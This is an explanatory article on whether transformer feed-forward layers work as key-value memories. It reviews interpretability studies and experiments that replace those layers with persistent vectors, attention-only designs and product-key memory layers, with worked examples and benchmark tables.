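# Replacing transformer feed-forward layers with explicit memory layers, as a test of whether feed-forward layers work as memory

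## How a feed-forward layer can be read as a memory

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Whatever it learns in training, from English grammar to the capital of Peru, must be stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of these parameters are in the feed-forward layers, which many researchers interpret as a memory. On this view, the layers hold a large set of key-value pairs, and the current input matches some of the keys and retrieves the corresponding values. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, gives this as its first hypothesis about where a transformer stores knowledge.

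Researchers can test this memory account by examining what the feed-forward layers of a trained model contain. They can also train a transformer with an undisputed memory in place of those layers and see what improves and what gets worse. How much a replacement can prove depends on what "memory" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different claims about a feed-forward layer, some much stronger than others.

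### The transformer block

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then sends the whole sequence through a stack of blocks. At any depth in the stack, each token position has one vector, called its hidden state. Each block changes the hidden states in two steps.

The first step is attention. It compares the hidden state at one position with those at earlier positions and brings over a weighted mix of information from the positions that match. Only here does anything pass between positions. The feed-forward layer (FFN for short, also called the MLP) comes next and processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere and no access to the neighbours. Both steps add their result to the hidden state and leave the rest of it in place. Leaving out some rescaling, a block computes

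$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{FF}(\tilde{x}).$$

In the text "The capital of Peru is", the embedding of "is" contains no information about Peru. Attention has to bring that information over from earlier positions before the feed-forward layer at "is" can use it. The input to a feed-forward layer is therefore a mixture of the token and its context, and much of the dispute about memory depends on this.

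In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count 4d² parameters per block for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward layer, where d is the length of the hidden state. With d = 1,024, that is about 4.2 million and 8.4 million parameters. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, therefore holds two thirds of the block's parameters.

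### Keys, values and a small example

Without its bias terms, the classic feed-forward layer is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V.$$

Here x is the hidden state, written as a row of d numbers. K and V are matrices of trained parameters with equally many rows, each row d numbers long. The function f is a nonlinearity, in the original transformer ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The memory reading comes from writing the same formula out row by row:

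$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

The product x·kᵢ measures how well the hidden state matches row i of K. The function f turns this match into a weight, and the layer adds up the rows of V, each multiplied by its weight. Each row of K is then a key, the row of V with the same number is its value, and the pair is a slot. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, usually call a slot a "neuron". *Locas* (2026) describes the key as determining when the slot is active and the value as determining what content comes out.

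A layer with three slots and hidden states of length two is small enough to work by hand. Let x = (1, 2).

| Key | Value | Match x·k | Weight with ReLU | Weight with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0) | (5, 5) | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |

With ReLU, the output is 1·(3, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) = (3, 2). The value (5, 5) is the largest of the three, but it contributes nothing because its key, (−1, 0), has a negative dot product with the input.

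The last column uses softmax, the function that attention uses. Softmax raises e to the power of each match and divides each result by their total, so that the weights sum to one. The output becomes about (0.95, 0.88). Geva and colleagues point out that this normalisation is the only difference between a feed-forward layer and the key-value "neural memories" that researchers had designed some years earlier.

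This small difference in the formula changes the layer's behaviour in several ways. Softmax makes the output a weighted average of the values, so adding a fourth slot with a good match would lower the other slots' weights, which ReLU would leave unchanged. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in the example the mismatched slot still adds about 0.18 to each coordinate. Doubling the input to (2, 4) doubles the ReLU output to (6, 4), while softmax moves more weight onto the best match and returns about (0.37, 0.89). If no key matches, a ReLU layer gives every slot zero weight and outputs zero, which a softmax layer cannot do.

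Most current models use a layer with a third matrix, known as SwiGLU. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, write it as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big((xW_{\text{up}}^{\top}) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}^{\top})\big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies number by number and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. They read the up-projection as the keys, the down-projection as the values, and the gate as a set of factors that amplify or suppress each slot. The picture survives, though more loosely, since two vectors now decide together when a slot is active, and the weight can be negative, in which case the slot subtracts its value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a case from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One slot there promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about who wrote one of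 the Gospels and a question about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and it does so through negative weights.

### What the slots of a trained model contain

Geva and colleagues were the first to examine what the slots of a trained language model contained. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 slots each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in all. They compared each key with the beginnings of all sentences in the training data, kept the 25 that matched it most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that appeared in at least three of them.

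The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". The patterns in the upper layers had more to do with topic, such as a key in layer 16 that responded to passages about television shows that shared no particular wording.

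The values gave a weaker result. A value has the same length as a hidden state, so one can pass it through the model's output step and see which word scores highest. Geva and colleagues compared that word with the word that followed the key's strongest match in the training data. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 agreement rose to at most 3.5 percent of slots, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004 percent. The method assumes that all layers represent words in the same way, which the paper calls naive. The low figures for the lower layers may therefore be due more to the method than to the slots.

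These findings support the view that a feed-forward layer is a memory that links patterns in text to likely continuations. For example, the slots that Geva and colleagues describe link "in large" to "part" and "ship of the" to "line". Few of their examples look like encyclopedic facts.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for studying single slots. For some years the field preferred sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to break a layer's activity into more readable pieces. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that feed-forward layers can be interpreted nearly as well without them, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the autoencoders' features. In October 2026 Cammarata went further in *Neural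 Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons directly. This argument rests on a preliminary estimate, reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, that near 90 percent of neurons in one open model have one main job when positive and negative activations are taken separately. The article also reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, that the essay defines "one job" too loosely. Shone and Dunlap studied a narrower question, how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment, and found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

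However, a slot that detects a pattern as one step in a calculation could be just as readable as one that stores a fact.

### Four claims in one word

People who call a feed-forward layer a memory may mean that (1) it has key-value form, (2) it selects only a few slots, (3) its content can be looked up from the tokens alone, without the context, or (4) it contains facts, so that removing the layer, or the right slots, removes those facts. Someone can accept any one of the last three claims without accepting the other two.

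A feed-forward layer does have the form of a key-value memory, but so does nearly any network with two layers of weights. Multiplying a vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinearity and multiplying by a second matrix always gives a weighted sum of the second matrix's rows. Even an untrained layer with random weights has keys and values. For example, a ReLU layer that takes a single number as input, with keys 1 and −1 and the value 1 for both, is a two-slot key-value memory, but it does arithmetic: it outputs the input's absolute value. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, note that feed-forward networks can in principle learn any function, including lookup tables. The form fits a layer that recalls and a layer that computes equally well, so we can't tell from it which one a trained model has.

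The claim that a layer selects among its slots is different, because it could easily be false. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of the 4,096 slots in a layer, so most slots stayed inactive but hundreds contributed. The output was a blend of these contributions, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word of any single slot.

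Newer measurements count how many slots a model needs, which is more useful than counting how many are nonzero. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In an MoE model, a feed-forward layer is split into many smaller networks, called experts, and a small trained router picks only a few of them for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9 percent rise and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number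 kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An ordinary layer is therefore selective, in the sense that most of its slots can be switched off for any given token, but it still uses far more slots than a lookup that returns one entry or a handful.

An ordinary feed-forward layer cannot strictly look up content from the tokens alone, because its address is the hidden state, which attention has already mixed with context. Jaiswal and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work on the memory account is that the queries to the supposed memory are uninterpretable and shift with the context. It is still an open question how much of the layer's work could be done by a token-addressed memory, whose address depends only on the input tokens. Geva and colleagues found that many keys in the lower layers respond to a particular last word, which suggests that such a memory might do a fair amount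 of the work there and less higher up.

Most people have the claim about storage in mind, and it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to correct or delete knowledge in a model. The evidence on it is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than delete it as intended.

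Removing a feed-forward layer must destroy any facts stored in it, but a loss of recall after removal does not prove that the layer stored them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a transformer can store facts in the geometry of its learned embeddings and use only a small feed-forward network to select among them. Deleting that network makes recall fail, even though the facts were never in it.

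### Testing by replacement

An explicit memory layer is a lookup over trainable slots, used in place of a feed-forward layer or beside it. By design, it has at least one of the properties that the memory account ascribes to ordinary feed-forward layers. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes the purpose of the replacement as making the feed-forward layer's implicit memory function explicit and easier to inspect.

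Replacing a feed-forward layer can test a claim about what it does, for example that it only retrieves a few slots. If that claim is true, a layer that can only retrieve a few slots should do about as well in its place, at equal size and after equal training. If the new model does clearly worse, either the ordinary layer was doing something the lookup cannot do or the lookup is harder to train, and it takes further experiments to tell which. If the new model does just as well, a transformer can manage with that kind of memory, but this would not show that ordinary transformers contain one. *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiment of this type, which moved the feed-forward parameters into attention as a fixed set of keys and values. Geva and colleagues wrote that the change worked in practice but did not reveal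 much about the role of ordinary feed-forward layers.

Two models can be of "equal size" in total parameters, in computation per token, or in both, and the result of a comparison can depend on which is matched. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so computation grows with the number of parameters. A model with a mixture of experts or a large memory layer may hold billions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them, its active parameters, on any one token. One model built by Jaiswal and colleagues has 737 million parameters in total, but only 245 million count as active because a precomputed table can replace its feed-forward layers after training. Its perplexity on a standard collection of web text (a measure of how badly a model predicts, so lower is better) was 22.1. This was worse than the 19.7 of a dense model with the same total,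 but better than the 23.2 of a dense model with 265 million parameters, roughly the memory model's active count.

Berges and colleagues tried to match their memory models with baselines on both computation and parameter count. Memory layers add many parameters but almost no computation, so a dense model that uses the same computation has fewer parameters. They therefore also trained mixture-of-experts models, each with the fewest experts that gave it more parameters than the corresponding memory model. This took 16 experts at the smallest scale and four at the largest. If a memory model still performs better than the matching mixture-of-experts model, extra parameters alone cannot be the reason.

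If feed-forward layers store facts, then more or better memory should help most on factual tasks, where the model must already have the answer from training. An example is "What is the capital of Australia?" The usual benchmarks are TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) names both as containing many questions that a model can answer by recalling a stored fact. In a reasoning task, the model has to work out the answer from how the parts of the question fit together, and no stored sentence needs to contain it. For example, the model might be asked what "it" refers to in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Jaiswal and colleagues make much the same distinction and count Winogrande, a benchmark of pronoun puzzles like this one, as a reasoning task, although these puzzles also require some knowledge of the objects they describe.

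## Persistent vectors: folding the feed-forward layer into attention

A feed-forward layer in key-value form works much like attention, except that attention computes new keys and values from each text, while the feed-forward layer uses the same ones for every text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that a single layer could do both jobs, and in 2019 they built a transformer without separate feed-forward layers. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original transformer's inventors had already tried attention in place of feed-forward layers and seen some improvement.

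### Building the merged layer

The construction starts from an ordinary feed-forward layer, puts softmax in place of ReLU and drops the bias terms. This leaves

$$\mathrm{softmax}(xK^{\top})V,$$

which is attention with the hidden state x as its query, the vector that attention compares with the keys.

The fixed keys and values can then move into the attention layer itself. Attention runs several small lookups side by side, called heads. Each head turns the hidden state into a short query q, and turns the hidden states of the context into keys k and values v. Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave every head N extra pairs of its own, the persistent vectors. If we write m for the persistent keys and u for the persistent values, and leave out position information, one head computes

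$$y = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{q\cdot k_c/\sqrt{d_h}}\, v_c \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{q\cdot m_i/\sqrt{d_h}}\, u_i}{\sum_{c} e^{q\cdot k_c/\sqrt{d_h}} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{q\cdot m_i/\sqrt{d_h}}},$$

where c runs over the positions in the context and d_h is the length of the query.

The persistent vectors compete with the context for attention weight because they share a denominator. If the exponentials for the context add up to 6 and those for the persistent vectors add up to 2, the persistent vectors receive 25 percent of the weight. If the context held a much better match and its total rose to 18, their share would fall to 10 percent. In an ordinary block, the feed-forward layer adds its full output however well the context matches the query.

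The merged layer also applies attention and the persistent vectors at the same time, whereas an ordinary block applies attention before its feed-forward layer. In "The capital of Peru is", attention in an ordinary block can bring information about Peru to the position of "is", and the feed-forward layer in the same block can then respond to it. In the merged layer, a persistent key can respond to that information at "is" only if an earlier layer has already brought it there.

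Persistent vectors can replace a feed-forward layer without changing the number of parameters. With H heads, each persistent key or value has d/H numbers. Each head has N keys and N values, so the layer holds 2Nd parameters. A standard feed-forward layer with d_f hidden units has d_f keys and d_f values of length d, or 2d_f·d parameters. The two counts are equal when N = d_f, however many heads there are. The large character-level model had d = 512, eight heads, 36 layers and N = 2,048, which gave it about 75 million parameters in persistent vectors and 38 million in attention matrices. Each merged layer had 16,384 slots of length 64, whereas a standard feed-forward layer with the same number of parameters would have 2,048 slots of length 512.

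### The results of 2019

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their models to predict Wikipedia text. On enwik8 and text8, the models predict one character at a time, and the score is in bits per character, where lower is better. On WikiText-103, they predict words, and the score is perplexity.

| Benchmark | Merged model | Compared transformer |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small | 1.01 (39M parameters) | 1.02 (39M) |
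| enwik8, large | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8, small | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
| text8, large | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103 | 20.6 (133M) | 24.0 (151M) |

The small models give the cleanest comparison because the total parameters match and both sides use adaptive span, in which each attention head learns how far back to look. Merging the layers made almost no difference to their performance. The large merged models did about as well as transformers with nearly twice the parameters, but because the models differed in size, the saving may not come from the persistent vectors. On WikiText-103, the merged model was compared with Transformer-XL, which reuses hidden states from earlier stretches of text. Transformer-XL lacked adaptive span, so the gap of 3.4 points does not measure the effect of persistent vectors alone. A larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters,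 reached 18.3.

A transformer of this size can lose all its feed-forward layers and predict text as well as before if attention gets the parameters back as fixed keys and values. This is good evidence that the key-value form is sufficient, but not that a model needs only a few slots at a time, because the large model compares its queries for every token with about 590,000 persistent keys across all heads and layers, and softmax gives each key some weight. The queries also depend on the context, as in an ordinary layer. The experiments measured only how well the models predicted text and did not separately test factual knowledge or reasoning.

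### What made the merged layer work

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained variants of the large text8 model with different numbers of persistent vectors. The model did poorly with none but well with as few as 1,024 per layer, which they took as a sign of how much feed-forward layers matter. But removing all the persistent vectors also removes two thirds of the model's parameters, and losing that many would probably make it worse whichever part of the model they came from.

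The other variants changed how the layer combined the persistent vectors with the context. One softmax over both sets of pairs worked better than a separate softmax for each. Reserving half the heads for the context and half for the persistent vectors did not work well, though this variant also used fewer parameters. Giving each layer one set of full-length persistent vectors, instead of a set per head, made the results worse. Part of the merged layer's success therefore seems to come from features that ordinary feed-forward layers don't have, which makes it harder to use these results to draw conclusions about ordinary layers.

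The variant closest to an ordinary transformer kept a separate feed-forward layer and only replaced its ReLU with softmax. It had 24 layers instead of 36, with 3,072 slots each, to keep the parameter count steady. It did worse than the merged model.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, later found a likely reason. They made the same change in a German-to-English translation model, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. Because softmax weights sum to one, the layer's output became much smaller than the hidden state it was added to, and the ratio of their variances fell from 0.27 to 0.01. Rescaling the output with layer normalisation brought the score back to 34.21.

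Even with this repair, ReLU did better than softmax in layers with 3,072 or more slots. Softmax made the layer behave more like a selective lookup, putting over 85 percent of the weight on the best-matching 0.2 percent of slots. This hurt performance because the other slots got too little training signal to learn distinct values.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that ordinary feed-forward layers benefit from imprecise recall. To estimate the imprecision, they imagine a layer with N random keys and values that receives one of its own keys as input. The output is the right value plus interference from all the others. With ReLU, the squared length of the interference is about N/(2d) times that of the right value. A standard layer has N = 4d, so the ratio is 2. For a softmax head with 64-dimensional queries and 2,048 slots, their formula gives a ratio of about 0.002.

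Trained keys are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide. The proposed explanation is that attention must pick out one word in the context, while a feed-forward layer must fit a whole training corpus into fixed weights and benefits from letting unrelated facts share slots. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic in which an activation function closer to softmax made the model's hidden units easier to interpret but lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA. If this explanation is right, a feed-forward layer may store a great deal of knowledge without a slot for each fact.

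*TokenFormer* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) went further than Sukhbaatar and colleagues by using trainable key-value pairs for every matrix multiplication inside the block, including those that produce attention's queries, keys and values. It too replaced softmax for these pairs. With standard softmax, the model reached 79.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Replacing the exponential with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, raised this to 81.7 percent, and a different normalisation raised it to 82.5 percent. The best version of this lookup is therefore close to an ordinary feed-forward layer with normalised matches.

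Giving up softmax also made it possible to add slots to a trained model without changing its output. A new slot whose key is all zeros has a match of zero, and GeLU turns zero into zero, so the slot has no effect until training changes its key. Softmax would give the same slot a positive weight. Wang and colleagues grew a language model from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters by adding slots, with 30 billion tokens of training at each step, though in this experiment they started the new slots at random values, not zero. The final perplexity was 11.77, against 11.63 for a same-sized transformer they trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens. A memory should ideally be able to grow this way, but the evaluation again used perplexity and general benchmarks and did not test factual knowledge separately.

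### Doing without fixed slots

If persistent vectors store knowledge, adding more of them should help more. *DFSMN-SAN with Persistent Memory Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (You, Su and colleagues, 2019) added them to a Mandarin speech recogniser that kept its feed-forward parts. The character error rate on one public test set fell from 4.95 to 4.48 percent with 64 vectors, but was 4.52 percent with 256. This is weak evidence about language models, since a speech recogniser may need few facts, but it suggests that persistent vectors can help in ways other than by adding storage.

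In July 2026, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues published a much better test, *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*. They removed the feed-forward layers without adding persistent vectors to replace them. They compared the resulting attention-only model, which had 20 layers and 24 million parameters, with three standard transformers. They tuned the learning rate for each design and trained all the models on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text rich in worked reasoning.

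| What the standard model matches | Layers | Parameters | Its lead in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87M | 0.470 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43M | 0.263 |
| Total parameters | 4 | 24M | 0.0055 |

A lead of 0.47 nats means the attention-only model's perplexity is 1.6 times as high, while a lead of 0.0055 nats means a difference in perplexity of about half a percent. The smaller lead was almost identical in two pairs of training runs, but in a third pair the standard model became unstable near the end and finished behind.

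The comparison at equal depth has the same flaw as the 2019 comparison without persistent vectors, in that the attention-only model has far fewer parameters. When Ndubuaku and colleagues used those parameters for more attention layers, the model recovered nearly all of the lost performance without any fixed slots, though it needed about twice the computation per token. They argue that a feed-forward layer mainly provides parameters that can write into the hidden state, and that attention's output matrices take over this role when the layer is removed. If so, the persistent vectors of 2019 may have mattered more as extra parameters than as a memory.

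Persistent vectors may also have mattered because they let a layer compute a nonlinear function of a single position, which is useful whether or not the vectors store any facts. If the context contains only one token, ordinary attention must give it all the weight, and each layer reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix, apart from some rescaling. With persistent vectors, softmax would still divide the weight between the token and the vectors.

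The remaining gap is related to context, because after the full training the attention-only model was behind only on the questions that open each document, where there is little earlier text to use. Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted that the gap would be largest on answers the model must recall from memory, as the memory account suggests. Instead, the attention-only model was slightly ahead on every type of answer, including memorisation exercises. Both models had seen nearly all of these documents in training, so the comparison concerns familiar text.

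They then revised the account and predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on ordinary educational web pages, where much of the text is hard to predict from context. The measured gap was 0.040 nats. This is consistent with the idea that feed-forward layers help when knowledge must come from the weights, but it could also reflect a more general advantage in processing single tokens.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, the standard model of equal size got 13.4 percent right and the attention-only model got 11.1 percent. On SciQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored higher, at 74.2 percent against 66.1. When both models trained on web pages instead, the attention-only model scored higher on LAMBADA and the two were level on SciQ. The standard model with 87 million parameters,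 most of them in feed-forward layers, also scored only 11.1 percent on LAMBADA. These results therefore do not clearly show a division between stored knowledge and use of context. Models this small score no better than chance on broad knowledge tests such as MMLU, so the experiment does not show whether larger models could store their facts equally well without feed-forward layers.

### What a formal equivalence can prove

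Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with algebra. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, start from an explicit knowledge base, a table E with one row per entry, which all layers share. Each layer has its own matrices for turning the entries into keys and values, and computes

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{(hW_Q)(EW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b(E)\right)EW_V + c.$$

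This is cross-attention, meaning attention from the hidden state h to a separate set of vectors, with three changes. ReLU replaces softmax so that irrelevant entries get zero weight, b(E) gives each entry its own threshold, and c is a bias. In this setting E is the same for every input, so one can multiply the matrices out in advance:

$$W_1 = \frac{W_Q(EW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_2 = EW_V, \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_1 + b)W_2 + c.$$

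The result is exactly a standard feed-forward layer. Guo and Chen turned attention into a feed-forward layer, the reverse of what Sukhbaatar and colleagues had done. Guo and Chen concluded that ordinary feed-forward layers retrieve knowledge from an implicit knowledge base. Because they considered the two designs equivalent, they expected identical performance and ran no experiments.

The algebra is correct, but it does not support the conclusion about knowledge. For example, the two-slot layer outputs the absolute value of a number if E has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), W_K maps them to the keys 1 and −1, and W_V maps both to the value 1. By the same derivation, this layer retrieves from a knowledge base with two entries, though it contains no knowledge in any ordinary sense. Any feed-forward layer can be written this way, with E as the identity matrix and all the weights in W_K and W_V. The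 "knowledge base" then only numbers the slots.

With a more realistic E, we can no longer conclude that the two models will perform identically. When Guo and Chen estimate the computation required, they assume that an entry is as long as the hidden state. Every layer's W₂ must then be a product of the same narrow table E and some other matrix, whereas an ordinary transformer can learn each W₂ independently. So every model with a shared knowledge base of this kind is a transformer, but most transformers do not correspond to such a model. Only an experiment could show how much this restriction reduces performance.

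The equivalence is still useful for carrying designs from one kind of layer to the other. Zhong and colleagues use it to ask whether feed-forward layers would benefit from multiple heads. But it doesn't show that the feed-forward layer is where a model stores its knowledge, because the key-value form suits attention's own projections about as well. When Wang and colleagues put those projections into key-value form too, their image model scored 82.1 percent, against 82.3 percent for a standard model with the same number of parameters.

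*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests whether a transformer reads facts from its feed-forward layer by changing the facts stored there. The researchers build a feed-forward layer that stores a chosen set of facts, freeze it inside a one-layer transformer, and train the rest of the model to find a key token among junk tokens and output the matching value. They then swap in a layer that stores different facts. If the answers follow the new facts, the transformer reads facts from the layer and has not memorised them in its attention weights.

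This worked when the transformer and the inserted layer shared their embeddings, the researchers froze the normalisation before the layer, attention passed its values on unchanged, and there were no residual connections, which carry the hidden state around each layer. Under these conditions, a feed-forward layer can serve as a replaceable store of facts. An ordinary transformer has residual connections and trains its attention matrices, so it can also store facts outside its feed-forward layers.

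## Product-key memory: choosing a few slots among a million

Persistent vectors take part in the lookup for every token, so using ten times as many takes ten times as much computation. A memory that reads only the values of its best matches needs less computation, but it still has to compare the input with every key to find them. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) avoided most of these comparisons. Their layer can hold a million slots and uses about a hundred of them for each token. Because a product-key memory can only use a few slots at a time, it directly tests the claim that a feed-forward layer selects a few slots.

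### How the lookup works

The memory takes the place of the feed-forward layer in a block. A small query network, often a single matrix, first turns the hidden state x into a query q(x) of 512 numbers. The layer scores each key by its dot product with the query and keeps the k slots with the highest scores, which is top-k selection. It then applies softmax to those k scores and returns the weighted sum of the values:

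$$m(x) = \sum_{i \in I} w_i v_i, \qquad w = \mathrm{softmax}\big((q(x)\cdot k_i)_{i \in I}\big),$$

where I is the set of selected slots.

Product keys make the selection cheap. The layer trains two small sets of half-keys, each half-key 256 numbers long. Joining any member of the first set to any member of the second gives a full key, so two sets of 1,024 half-keys define 1,024² = 1,048,576 keys without the layer ever writing them out. If the layer also cuts the query into halves q₁ and q₂, the score of a full key is the sum of two half-scores:

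$$q \cdot (c_i, c'_j) = q_1 \cdot c_i + q_2 \cdot c'_j.$$

The layer therefore scores the half-keys in each set, keeps the k best from each, adds the two half-scores for each of the k² possible pairs, and picks the k best pairs.

This search is exact. If a pair contains a half-key that is not among the k best of its set, replacing that half-key with any of those k gives a pair with a higher score. At least k pairs therefore score higher than the original, so it cannot be among the k best.

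For example, two sets of three half-keys give nine slots. Let k = 2, and let the half-scores be 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 in the first set and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in the second.

| | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| **0.4** | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **0.1** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The layer keeps 0.9 and 0.4 from the first set and 0.7 and 0.6 from the second, so it computes only the four sums in the upper left corner: 1.6, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0. It selects the two highest, 1.6 and 1.5, and softmax gives them weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. One of the sums it skips, 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, is higher than the lowest of the four, but this doesn't change the result because the layer uses only the top two.

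Searching a set K of ordinary keys takes |K|·d_q multiplications, where d_q is the length of the query. For product keys, Lample and colleagues give the cost as

$$O\big((\sqrt{|K|} + k^2)\, d_q\big).$$

With 1,024² slots, k = 32 and d_q = 512, the ordinary search takes about 537 million multiplications per query, while the formula gives (1,024 + 1,024) × 512, or about one million. The formula overestimates the count, because a pair's score is the sum of two numbers the layer has already computed. Scoring the half-keys takes about 524,000 multiplications, roughly a thousandth of the ordinary search.

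Like attention, the layer has several heads. Each head has its own query network and half-keys, but all heads share one table of values, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. The main experiments used four heads with k = 32 and 512² = 262,144 slots, so each token read at most 128 values, about 0.05 percent of the table. Different heads rarely chose the same slots. Training changes a value only when a token selects it, so Lample and colleagues gave the values four times the learning rate of the other parameters.

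### The results of 2019

Lample and colleagues trained their models on 28 billion words of English news and measured perplexity on articles they had held back. These are the results for models with hidden states of length 1,024:

| Layers | No memory | One memory | Two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| 24 | 16.0 | 14.6 | not tested |

A model with 12 layers and one memory reached a perplexity of 15.6, better than the 16.0 of a model with 24 layers and no memory, and ran almost twice as fast. But it also had more parameters. Its table of values alone had 268 million, while the 12 additional blocks of the deeper model had about 151 million. The result shows that a large memory can add many parameters with little extra computation, but not that a parameter is more useful in a memory slot than in an ordinary neuron.

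Smaller experiments with six-layer models varied the number of slots. All six-layer figures here are for models with one memory. The same model without a memory had a perplexity of 23.0.

| Slots | Perplexity with batch normalisation | Slots used | Perplexity without it | Slots used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 23.0 | 100% | 22.8 | 100% |
| 262,144 | 19.8 | 97.9% | 20.5 | 64.4% |
| 1,048,576 | 18.0 | 80.3% | 19.8 | 25.8% |

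A memory needed about 16,000 slots to match the feed-forward layer it replaced, while ordinary layers of that time had only a few thousand. Adding more slots kept helping, and growing the memory to a million slots lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 18.0 with almost no change in the model's speed.

Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate of the query so that it has mean zero and variance one across a batch of tokens. Keys start out at random and cover the space fairly evenly. If the queries bunch together in one region, most keys are never selected, so their values are never trained. Normalisation prevents this by spreading the queries out. Without it, the largest memory used only about 270,000 of its slots and had the same perplexity as a memory a quarter of its size that used nearly all of its own, so the unused slots seem to have added nothing.

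Besides being faster, product keys helped the model learn. With 147,456 slots, a model with ordinary keys used 10 percent of them and reached a perplexity of 22.1, while one with product keys used almost all of them and reached 20.7. This is likely because each half-key is shared by 384 slots, so training updates it whenever a token selects any of them.

The memory's position also mattered. Perplexity was 21.5 with the memory in the first layer, improved steadily to 19.8 in the fifth, and was 20.3 in the sixth and last. Lample and colleagues suggest that a memory needs queries more abstract than the input words, and layers above it to process what it returns.

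The first half of this suggestion fits how the block works. In "The capital of Peru is", a first-layer query at "is" can draw on only one round of attention, so it may contain little information about which country and which property are in question. The first-layer memory used all its slots, but much more unevenly than memories in other layers, probably because common words keep producing similar queries. It was still clearly better than no memory. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because it rests on a difference of half a point between the last two layers. If the second half is right, a retrieved value is often something later layers use to work out the answer, rather than the answer itself.

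### In place of the feed-forward layer or beside it

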